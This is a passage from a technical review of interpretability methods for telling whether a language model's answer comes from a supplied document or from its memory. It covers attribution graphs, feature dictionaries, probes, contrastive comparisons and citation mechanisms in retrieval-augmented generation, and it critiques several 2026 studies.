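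The researchers repeated the comparison for cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They found that, roughly, a concept has an even chance of getting its own feature when it appears once in every N tokens of training text, where N is the number of features in the dictionary that are ever active. Only about 12 million features in the largest dictionary were ever active, so its threshold was about one mention per 12 million tokens.

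By this rule, a dictionary is very unlikely to have a feature for a minor public figure. Suppose an athlete's name appears 1,000 times in a training corpus of 10 trillion tokens, or once per 10 billion. That may well be enough for a large model to learn the athlete's sport, but a dictionary would need around 10 billion active features to have a 50% chance of including the athlete. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. The rule comes from sparse autoencoders and may not hold exactly for transcoders, but in this example the transcoder has less than 1/300 of the features the rule requires.

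Larger dictionaries may also help less than the rule suggests. If a common concept can be described in ever finer detail, training may keep adding features for it instead of for rare concepts. In one simulation of this, a dictionary with 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts.

The same bias appears in features for single tokens. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined features in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that respond to just one token. Two thirds of them were for tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency. Only 28% were for tokens ranked below 10,000th, although those make up about four fifths of GPT-2's vocabulary. Most rare tokens share features with other tokens.

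A rare name may have a feature in one dictionary but not in another. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared dictionaries trained from different random starting points and found that the features that changed were concentrated among the rarely active ones. Redrawing the graph with a second dictionary is therefore a weaker check for a rare name than for a famous one, because the path from the name may disappear only because the second dictionary has no feature for it.

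A graph can contain information about an entity even when no single feature represents that entity. Features for "large city that isn't a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Similarly, the path for a little-known tennis player might run through features for Hungarian surnames, athletes and the 1990s. An investigator who saw those labels would probably conclude that the model had guessed from the type of name, even though it had recalled something about that player. If no combination of features fits, the recall ends up in error nodes.

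This biases the graph toward the note when the note and the model's memory agree. If the note correctly gives the sport of a minor player whom the model remembers, the path from the note will have clear features, because "tennis" is a common word, but the path from the player's name may have no recognisable ones. The answer will then appear to come from the note, even if memory contributed just as much. For a rare name, the lack of a visible recall path is therefore only weak evidence that the model recalled nothing.

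### Names in pieces and unusual text

The tokenizer keeps common names as single tokens but splits most rare ones into fragments. The model has to combine these fragments before it can recall anything about the person, and much of this happens in early layers. In a graph, the path from a rare name may therefore start at several tokens, some of which have unrelated meanings. For example, a feature for the word "bat" at the start of "Batkin" would be unrelated to the person.

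Fragments also complicate the trace when the rare name is the answer. If a user asks who signed a report, the model produces the surname one token at a time, and each token needs its own graph. The first fragment is the most informative because once the model has written "Tol", it could complete "Tolkien" from memory alone, even if it took "Tol" from the report. The model can't complete an invented surname from memory, so it would have to take the later fragments from the prompt too.

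The dictionary also fits unusual text less well. The scrambled malware request, with its error nodes, is an extreme case, but an invented surname in an otherwise normal sentence is much less unusual.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, measured how a smaller disturbance, typos, affects sparse autoencoders. They trained a small GPT-2 model on simple children's stories without typos, then trained autoencoders on its activity. When they put a typo in every word of a story, nearly 30% more features were active on average in the layer they report. A score that combines reconstruction error with the activity of rarely used features rose from 527.9 on clean text to 568.7 when half the words had typos. The model read one character at a time, so the result can't be due to typos splitting words into different tokens, which would be an additional problem in ordinary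 models.

The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, where typos activated many additional features. Typos in 5% of the words also lowered the model's accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 66.7% to 51.0%. Suresh and colleagues conclude that unusual input leads models to represent spurious concepts unrelated to the text. If so, some of the extra nodes in a graph are real parts of a confused computation. But they could also appear because the dictionary has no features for the model's activity and approximates it poorly with others. The number of active features doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

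These experiments tested typos rather than names. Large models' training data also includes many invented names from fiction, whereas the small GPT-2's training data contained no typos. Given the results, graphs are probably less complete at unfamiliar names, but the size of the difference is unknown. Where they are less complete, the error nodes also widen the range of possible values for the note's share of the influence.

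### Features that the model suppressed

Haiku answers "Basketball" to the question about Jordan partly because its "can't answer" features are inactive. A standard attribution graph contains only active features, so it can't show this. Lindsey and colleagues knew to check these features because they had been active for Batkin. They then traced what was suppressing them in the Jordan prompt.

If the prompt asks for Korrish's sport without a note, a chat model will probably decline to answer, and the graph should show "can't answer" features. With the note, the model answers "tennis", so something must have outweighed or suppressed those features. The ordinary graph for the prompt with the note would show only how "tennis" reached the answer. An investigator could add the "can't answer" features to that graph by hand, which could reveal whether the note suppressed them.

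For Jordan, the model could copy "basketball" from the note, while its recognition of him suppresses the "can't answer" features. Memory would then have contributed to the answer without supplying the sport. None of the experiments on known-entity features put the answer in the prompt, so it is still unknown whether a note can suppress those "can't answer" features without help from memory.

This method finds only features that are active on at least one of the prompts compared. Without such a comparison, investigators do not yet have a reliable way to find, among millions of inactive features, the ones whose inactivity mattered.

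### Comparing a real name with an invented one

Comparing two prompts can also help to tell recall from a guess. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, does this without a trained dictionary, so a rare name can't be missing from it. The method runs a model on two closely matched prompts, subtracts one internal vector from the other, and scores every token in the vocabulary against the difference:

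Δlogits = W · (h₁ − h₂)

Here h₁ and h₂ are the residual streams at the same layer and at the chosen token in each prompt, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. What the two prompts share largely cancels. The highest-scoring tokens indicate what the first prompt added, and the lowest-scoring tokens indicate what the second added.

The main experiments used Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. It continued "Nikola Tesla, born in 1856, invented the" with "Tesla coil", and a similar sentence about the fictitious Ludvig von Vogelkirche with "first practical electric motor". Both answers are specific, but the vectors differed. The top tokens on Tesla's side of the difference included "alternating" and "electric", while those on Vogelkirche's side were pieces of his name, such as "Vog" and "von". Similarly, the tokens for Marie Curie were about radioactivity,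 while those for a fictitious scientist were only name fragments.

Vogelkirche's name is seven tokens longer than Tesla's, which could have distorted the comparison. Tuomi therefore repeated it with an invented name, Halvard Kessler, in prompts with the same number of tokens. Tesla, Curie and Newton still added facts, while Kessler added only fragments and unrelated words.

The most useful comparison is between two mountains in New Zealand, the real Mount Cook and the invented Mount Silverhorn. The model gave 3,724 metres for Cook, which it had learned, and about 2,800 for Silverhorn, which it made up. The entropy of its predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, was 2.14 for the real height and 2.36 for the invented one, so an investigator could hardly tell recall from invention by the model's confidence. But Cook's side of the difference contained words such as "volcano"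 and "climbers", while Silverhorn's contained only round numbers such as 1100 and 1200. Entropy did separate real inventors (1.5 to 2.5) from invented ones (3.4 to 6.3), so it can help, but in some cases it fails without any sign that it has.

The examples were selected from several hundred readings of one small model, and Tuomi cautions that a fact missing from a reading doesn't prove the model lacks it. In Phi-2, a token stands out from chance only if its direction accounts for at least about 0.9% of the squared length of the difference. The few facts a model knows about a minor athlete could easily fall below that threshold. The particular words are also unstable. Across five models that differed only in their random starting point, the top ten tokens for the same contrast had an average overlap of 0.08.

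Even if the method finds facts about a name, it shows only that the model retrieved them. Tesla's side of the difference contained the word "alternating", although the model's answer was a coil. If the prompt included a note, words about basketball on Jordan's side would show that memory was active, but the investigator would still have to intervene to find out whether memory contributed to the answer.

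### Using an invented name as a control

Reading is therefore hard to study without interference from memory. If the text uses a famous name, the model may answer from memory. An invented name rules that out, but the tracing tool may detect the least with such names and the model may process them differently, so a clear result may not hold for famous names.

No published work appears to measure how the share of influence from error nodes, or the success rate of interventions, changes with how common a name is. The results on typos, scrambled text and missing features all suggest that tracing gets worse for rare names, but none comes from comparing graphs for famous, obscure and invented names in the same note. A simple study could group names like Brzezinka's by popularity and report the replacement score and the effect of a standard intervention for each group.

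The evidence is mixed on whether the model itself processes rare words differently from common ones. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) found that rare tokens activate influential neurons that common tokens do not, and that these neurons are spread across an MLP layer. It found no special attention routes for rare tokens. In the copying experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues, a search found some connections only for words of one frequency, but those connections helped almost as much with words of other frequencies. These results are compatible if models copy rare and common words in much the same way but process them differently in the MLP layers.

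That would make the dilemma less serious for the sport example, where the model has to copy the common word "tennis" and only the person's name is rare. If the answer were an invented surname, the unusual tokens would lie directly on the path under study.

The name can still change how much the model uses the note. The weights in an attention head add up to 1, so a head that attends less to an unfamiliar name must attend more to something else, which could be the note. Recognising Jordan may also stop the model from declining to answer, whereas for Korrish only the note can do this. Both effects would make the model depend on the note more for Korrish than for Jordan, so a test with the invented name would overstate how much the model relies on the note when the name is famous.

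A successful test on Korrish still shows that the features at "tennis" can carry an answer from the note and that suppressing them can block it. It can't show that the model used the equivalent features when answering about Jordan. A failed test is harder to interpret, because the path may be wrong or the dictionary may fit the unfamiliar name badly.

Memory can influence the answer even when the name is invented. The model may associate a Hungarian-sounding surname with water polo, which would make it more likely to answer "water polo" regardless of the note. The investigator should first ask the question without the note, then choose a sport for the note to which the model gave a low probability.

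Intermediate cases can show which difference between the names matters:

| Note | Could memory supply the answer? | Does the model recognise the name? | Is the name made of common words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan plays basketball | yes | yes | yes |
| Michael Jordan's umbrella is green | no, apart from a guess | yes | yes |
| Wilson Brown plays tennis | no, apart from a guess | no | yes |
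| Daven Korrish plays tennis | no, apart from a guess | no | no |

The umbrella note avoids much of the dilemma because it combines a famous name with a fact that the model can't have learned. If the path from "green" to the answer resembles the path from "tennis" in the note about Wilson Brown, recognising the name probably has little effect on copying. If the graphs for Brown and Korrish differ, the likely cause is the unusual spelling or how the model splits it into tokens. Brzezinka reduced the token problem by choosing invented names with about as many tokens as the real ones, and anyone inventing names for a test can do the same.

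The umbrella question isn't about Jordan's sport, so the features that recall basketball shouldn't compete with the note. The investigator can use this question to study how the model reads a note about a famous person, but needs the original basketball prompt to study the effect of a memory that agrees with the note.

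## Tracing answers drawn from retrieved documents, compared with cheaper checks

The notes in the earlier examples were one sentence long, but a deployed system usually searches a collection of documents and puts several passages in the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) drew attribution graphs for RAG answers and compared the right answers with the wrong ones.

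### Graphs of right and wrong answers

The researchers used Llama-3 8B Instruct and three question sets: HotpotQA, MuSiQue and the similar 2WikiMultihopQA. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the researchers used a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to grade the answers. For each question set, they drew graphs for 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones.

They then combined the features at each token, so that each node stands for a token instead of a feature. This lets investigators compare thousands of graphs without labelling anything by hand, but it removes the information that would help most to tell whether the model read the answer in the document or recalled it. If a graph has an edge from Michael Jordan's name to the answer, the investigator can no longer see whether the name's influence passed through features for what the model remembers about him.

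Guo and colleagues described each graph with six numbers:

| Measure | What it counts | In graphs for right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Longest path | Steps in the longest chain of edges | Higher |
| Average degree | Edges into and out of a typical node | Higher |
| Density | Edges as a share of all possible edges | Higher |
| Disconnected triads | Share of three-node groups with no edges between them | Lower |
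| Branching triads | Share of three-node groups in which two nodes point to the third | Higher |
| Maximum PageRank | How far one node dominates the flow of influence | Lower |

The differences went in the same direction in all three question sets, and Qwen-3 8B gave similar results. Right answers also had more of their activity in the middle layers (roughly 8 to 18) and less in the early layers than wrong answers did. The researchers conclude that the model reaches right answers through deeper processing that draws on evidence from more places.

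The six measures are not independent. In a graph with n nodes, for example, density is the average degree divided by 2(n − 1). Several of the measures also depend on how many tokens the prompt and the written reasoning contain, and the researchers don't report matching right and wrong answers for length or difficulty. Easier questions might produce differently shaped graphs regardless of how well the model used its evidence.

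To study how the errors arise, Guo and colleagues took 667 MuSiQue questions and supplied both useful and distracting passages. They divided the tokens into the question, the parts of the answer that match the retrieved text, and the parts that don't. Right answers showed more influence between the tokens of the question, while wrong answers showed more influence from the question to the parts of the answer that match the retrieved text. The difference began in the first eight layers. The researchers attribute the errors to the model relying on text that superficially resembles the question before it has properly processed the question.

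However, the labels record only whether an answer was right, so the study doesn't show whether the model read a right answer in the passages or recalled it. The paper calls right answers "faithful", but that label would also cover an answer the model remembered while ignoring every passage, and it would exclude a false statement the model copied accurately. Dividing answers by whether they match the retrieved text doesn't solve this, because "basketball" matches the note about Jordan even if the model recalled it.

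Memory might explain part of the main result. A model that already knows the answer can get it right without depending much on the passages. When it doesn't know, it has to rely on the passages and will make more mistakes. Wrong answers would then seem to depend mostly on retrieved text, even if relying on that text never caused the errors. A simple check would be to separate the right answers the model could give without any passages from those it couldn't.

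### Detecting and correcting errors with the graphs

Guo and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from a graph whether the answer was right. For each question set, they used half of the graphs for training and validation and half for testing. Averaged over the three sets, the classifier improved accuracy by 11.53% over a fairly weak baseline, in which the model judged its own answer. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity would take much less computation than producing a graph, but the study doesn't compare the two. Knowing that an answer is probably right also doesn't show what evidence it relies on.

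In the last experiment, the researchers changed the model's attention on the 667 questions with mixed passages. In the early layers, they multiplied attention between question tokens by 1.5 and attention to the retrieved text by 0.5. In the later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the text the model had generated by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, which is about 34 more correct answers. The result only modestly supports their account of the errors, because they had found the pattern in the same 667 questions and didn't test random changes of similar size.

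One of their examples also suggests a different explanation. The question was when Allied troops landed in the region bordering the Sahel. Before the model's early attention to the passages was halved, it replied that they mentioned North Africa and Operation Torch but didn't give the date. Afterward, it correctly answered 8 November 1942. If the first reply described the passages accurately, the date must have come from memory. Halving the attention could therefore have raised accuracy partly by making the model rely less on the passages, when an auditor wants it to rely on them more. Editing the dates in the passages and asking again would show how often this happened.

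### How a model decides to cite

Most users of these systems see citations, not graphs. A citation would be good evidence of an answer's source if the model computed it from whatever determined the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) tests this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using one-sentence documents such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". The prompt asked for the capital of Uganda and told the model to cite the document only if the model had used it. A second version replaced the document with an unrelated sentence that had the same structure.

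The researchers selected prompts on which the model cited the relevant document but not the unrelated one. They then copied internal activity from one run into the other and calculated

score = (L(patched) − L(unrelated)) / (L(relevant) − L(unrelated))

where L is the logit of the bracket that opens a citation minus the logit of a full stop. Suppose L is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one. If copying one component's activity into the second run raises L to 1, the score is 3/6, so that component restored half of the difference.

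The citation depended on many components. Early on, the first MLP layer added information at the word "Uganda" in the document, and this information later reached the word "Uganda" in the question. Copying the activity at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Many heads and MLPs in the middle layers then contributed. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. Citation therefore seems to require several conditions at once.

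Activity at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences, though one would expect it to be if the model decided to cite because it had taken "Kampala" from the document. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on a shortcut, checking whether the document and the question mention the same entity, and that this check may run alongside the process that produces the answer.

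The experiment can't fully establish this, because every relevant document contained both the entity and the answer. A document that mentioned Uganda but not its capital would help separate their effects. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how much of the mechanism is shared. They studied only one model.

The interventions show that citations can change while answers mostly stay the same. Multiplying the outputs of the important components by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Multiplying a smaller set by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents and slightly reduced accuracy. Citing and answering seem less separate on HotpotQA, where the prompts contain several documents. Strengthening the components raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, so some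 of them probably help with answering too. The number of correct answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 4 to 124, out of 6,808.

An investigator can also test citations without examining the model's internals. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) uses a method from Wallat and colleagues, which copies a few words of the model's claim into a passage the model hadn't cited, leaves the originally cited passage in the prompt, and runs the model again. If the citation moves to the altered passage, the model was probably matching words. But if the copied words contain the answer, the altered passage also supports the claim, so citing it isn't necessarily a mistake.

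Checking whether the cited passage supports the claim works even less well. Abbas and colleagues replaced the true values in the passages with false ones, then checked the claims using a separate model trained to judge whether one text supports another. None of the 35 claims that a 7-billion-parameter model recalled from memory cited a passage containing the claimed value. The checker missed contradictions in the passages and gave recalled claims a higher average support score (0.33) than claims the model had read from the passages (0.21).

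### A probe for the source of an answer

Researchers can also use a probe to look for the source of an answer in the model's internal activity, without a graph. Training examples in which the answer's source is known are hard to get. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* describes a way to make them from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. The researchers picked up to three names from each page and tested in three ways whether a model could produce each name without the page. If it could, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it, and removed a different name so that the probe couldn't tell the two kinds of passage apart by whether something was missing. Each prompt ended with a cue for the model to complete with the name.

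This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The main probe calculates

p = σ(w · (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + …) + b)

where p is the estimated probability that the model recalled the name, each h is the model's internal vector at one layer, and the α's are weights that add up to 1. Training sets the α's, the vector w and the constant b. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

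On new examples, the probe had an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92 when it read the vectors at the first token of the answer, and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. (F1 combines the share of cases of a given kind that a classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording alone predicts some of the labels, but far from all of them.

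The probe also scored between 0.92 and 0.996 in accuracy on two outside sets of questions. However, every question in one set came with a passage containing the answer and no question in the other had a passage, so a classifier that only detected whether there was a passage would have been right every time. The researchers ruled out that shortcut by pairing questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and the probe still labelled 92% of the answers as recalled.

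A harder test placed the right answer, word for word, in an unrelated passage. The main probe's accuracy fell to 0.724. A more complex probe, which had done slightly better on the original examples, fell to 0.541, close to chance. Evidently both probes had partly learned to detect whether the answer appeared in the prompt.

This affects how to read the probe's 87.1% figure for answers that both sources could supply:

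| Examples | Answer in memory? | Answer in the passage? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, recalled | yes | no | memory, by design |
| Training, read | no | yes | text, by design |
| Irrelevant passage | yes | no | probe answers "memory" for 92% |
| Both sources available | yes | yes | probe answers "text" for 87.1% |

The researchers correctly point out that a probe that only detected whether the model knew the fact would have output "memory" in the last row. But a probe that detected whether the answer was in the passage would have output "text", whichever source the model had used. The 87.1% might therefore mean that models usually take the answer from the passage when it is there, or that the probe usually detects the answer in the passage. We can't tell which, because there is no independent record of which source the model used.

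Prompts that contradict the model's memory don't settle this either. The probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 on prompts with a false statement, better than an earlier probe trained on such conflicts (0.64 to 0.76). But in these prompts, the model's answer appears in the text only when the model follows the false statement, so a probe could score well by detecting either which source the model used or whether the answer is in the prompt. It would be more informative to take a sample of answers that both sources could supply and compare the probe's labels with the effects of suppressing each path.

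The probe is attractive because it is inexpensive. Adding another model took at most about ten hours on one A100 chip, and generating the data cost $2.33 in fees the one time the researchers measured it. Once trained, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer. However, each new model needs its own probe, and an updated model may need a new one too.

### Comparing runs with and without the document

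In another approach, the investigator runs the model twice, once with the document and once without, and compares its internal activity. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, base their version on a psychological theory of how people distinguish things they perceived from things they imagined. At each selected layer ℓ, they calculate

shift(ℓ) = v(ℓ) · (h_with(ℓ) − h_without(ℓ))

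The two h's are the model's vectors at the last token of each prompt. v(ℓ) is the direction along which these differences varied most across 100 examples. A simple classifier then combines the shifts from 10 to 23 layers, depending on the model.

The classifier predicts whether the document was in the model's training data. For each of nine models, the researchers used 250 short Wikipedia passages, half of them labelled as seen in training. The AUC, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random seen passage above a random unseen one, ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Guessing would give 0.5, and the best methods based on the probability the model assigns to the passage's text scored 0.55 to 0.60. Replacing the unseen passages with ones on similar topics changed the AUC by at most 0.06 in the three models tested.

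The two-run comparison explains only part of this result. A classifier that used only the model's final-layer vector for the passage, from a single run, averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the two-run method. The classifier did better on both Llama models.

The labels are also doubtful. The "seen" passages date from before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018, but Llama 3.1 has a stated knowledge cutoff of December 2023. Its training data may well have included many of the "unseen" passages. If so, the classifier was partly separating older text from newer text. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the dates indicate only likely exposure.

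Results on other datasets are mixed. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.97 on excerpts from books, but no better than chance (0.49 to 0.55) on a third dataset. The researchers attribute the chance-level result to the seen and unseen texts coming from different collections. This explanation is doubtful, because a difference between the collections should make the two groups easier to tell apart.

Yu and colleagues also added random noise to blocks of layers to see whether they carried the signal. In Mistral, noise in the middle layers lowered the AUC by 0.045. In Llama, noise in a single late layer changed the AUC by only 0.001, while noise in seven late layers lowered it by 0.021, which suggests that the signal is spread over several layers. Noise in the first few layers lowered the AUC by 0.26 to 0.41 in all three models tested, probably because it disrupted everything that came later. When the researchers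 took the last token's activity from the run without the document and patched it into the run with the document, the AUC changed by less than 0.01. They attribute this to the model's ability to recover the information from other positions.

These tests measure the effect on the classifier, not on the model's answer. Even a large drop would show only that the layers carry information about the document's status, not that the model used that information. Whether the model saw a document in training doesn't determine the answer's source either, because the model can still take its answer from a document it has seen before, and it can recall a fact from a different document when given a new one. The researchers say their method can't certify which source a particular answer used.

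### Comparing predictions at a single word

Abbas and colleagues made a more direct comparison for individual claims. They looked at the word that stated the disputed value, such as a year, and measured how much the passages changed the model's predictions there. If the model was already confident about the year without the passages, it was more likely to have answered from memory. They compared this with other methods on the same claims, which they had labelled by editing the passages. The average results over six models were:

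| What the method measures | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Predictions at the disputed word, with and without the passages | 0.79 |
| Predictions for the whole sentence, with and without the passages | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Effect of individual passages on the claim's likelihood | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether the passages support the claim | 0.51 |

Checking one word helps because the rest of the sentence adds mostly noise. In practice, though, an investigator doesn't know in advance which word to check. When the researchers instead scored every number in the answer and used the most suspicious one, the AUC for one model fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

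Almost all the useful information came from the run without the passages. With the passages in the prompt, the model's confidence in the value did not indicate where the value came from in five of the six models. In the smallest model, which had only six recalled claims, the result was below chance. This doesn't contradict the probe results, because Abbas and colleagues tested only output probabilities, not methods that read internal activity. Running a probe on their edited claims would be an obvious next step.

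The comparison works less well on claims the model could already produce without the passages, which are the ones an auditor needs it for. For one model, the AUC was 0.65 on these claims and 0.81 on the others. Like asking the question without the note, the method measures what the model knew, which is only partly related to what it used.

Nor is the detector good enough to decide which claims a person should check. If missing a recalled claim costs c times as much as a false alarm, flagging claims is worthwhile only when

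share of flagged claims that were recalled > 1 / (1 + c)

If missing a recalled claim is as bad as flagging a claim wrongly, flagging helps only when more than half of the flagged claims are recalled ones. The highest share for any model was 45%. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%, and flagging reduced the weighted total of errors by 32% for the 14-billion-parameter model but by less than 8% for the others.

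### Choosing between the methods

These methods differ in how much computation and human time they need. Comparing predictions at one word takes two passes through the model, and ContextCite takes 32 to 256. Editing the text requires generating a whole new answer. A graph requires a suitable transcoder or a way to trace neurons. Birardi estimates that it also takes about two hours of an experienced person's time.

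It therefore makes sense to begin by asking the question without the document. If the model can't produce the answer, memory is an unlikely source, and an edit to the document can confirm that the answer follows it. The expensive methods are worth considering mainly for answers that the model can also give from memory, and there every method has some way of failing:

| Method | What it can show | What it needs | How it fails when both sources agree |
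|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the text | Whether the answer needed the text | Another run | The answer can stay the same even if the model had read it |
| Editing the text | Which source the model follows in a conflict | Another run and a believable false value | The edit creates a conflict that wasn't in the original run |
| Probe | Whether the model's activity resembles known cases of reading or recall | Internal access, labelled examples and a probe for each model | It may only detect that the answer is in the text |
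| With and without the document, internal activity | Whether the document was probably in the training data | Two runs, internal access and labelled examples | The model can still read a document it has seen before |
| With and without the document, predictions | Whether the model already knew the answer | Two runs and token probabilities | Knowing the answer doesn't mean the model recalled it |
| Graph plus intervention | Whether a particular path contributed to this answer | Internal access, a transcoder or neuron tracing, labels and controls | Backup paths, missing features and unexplained attention can hide a source's contribution |
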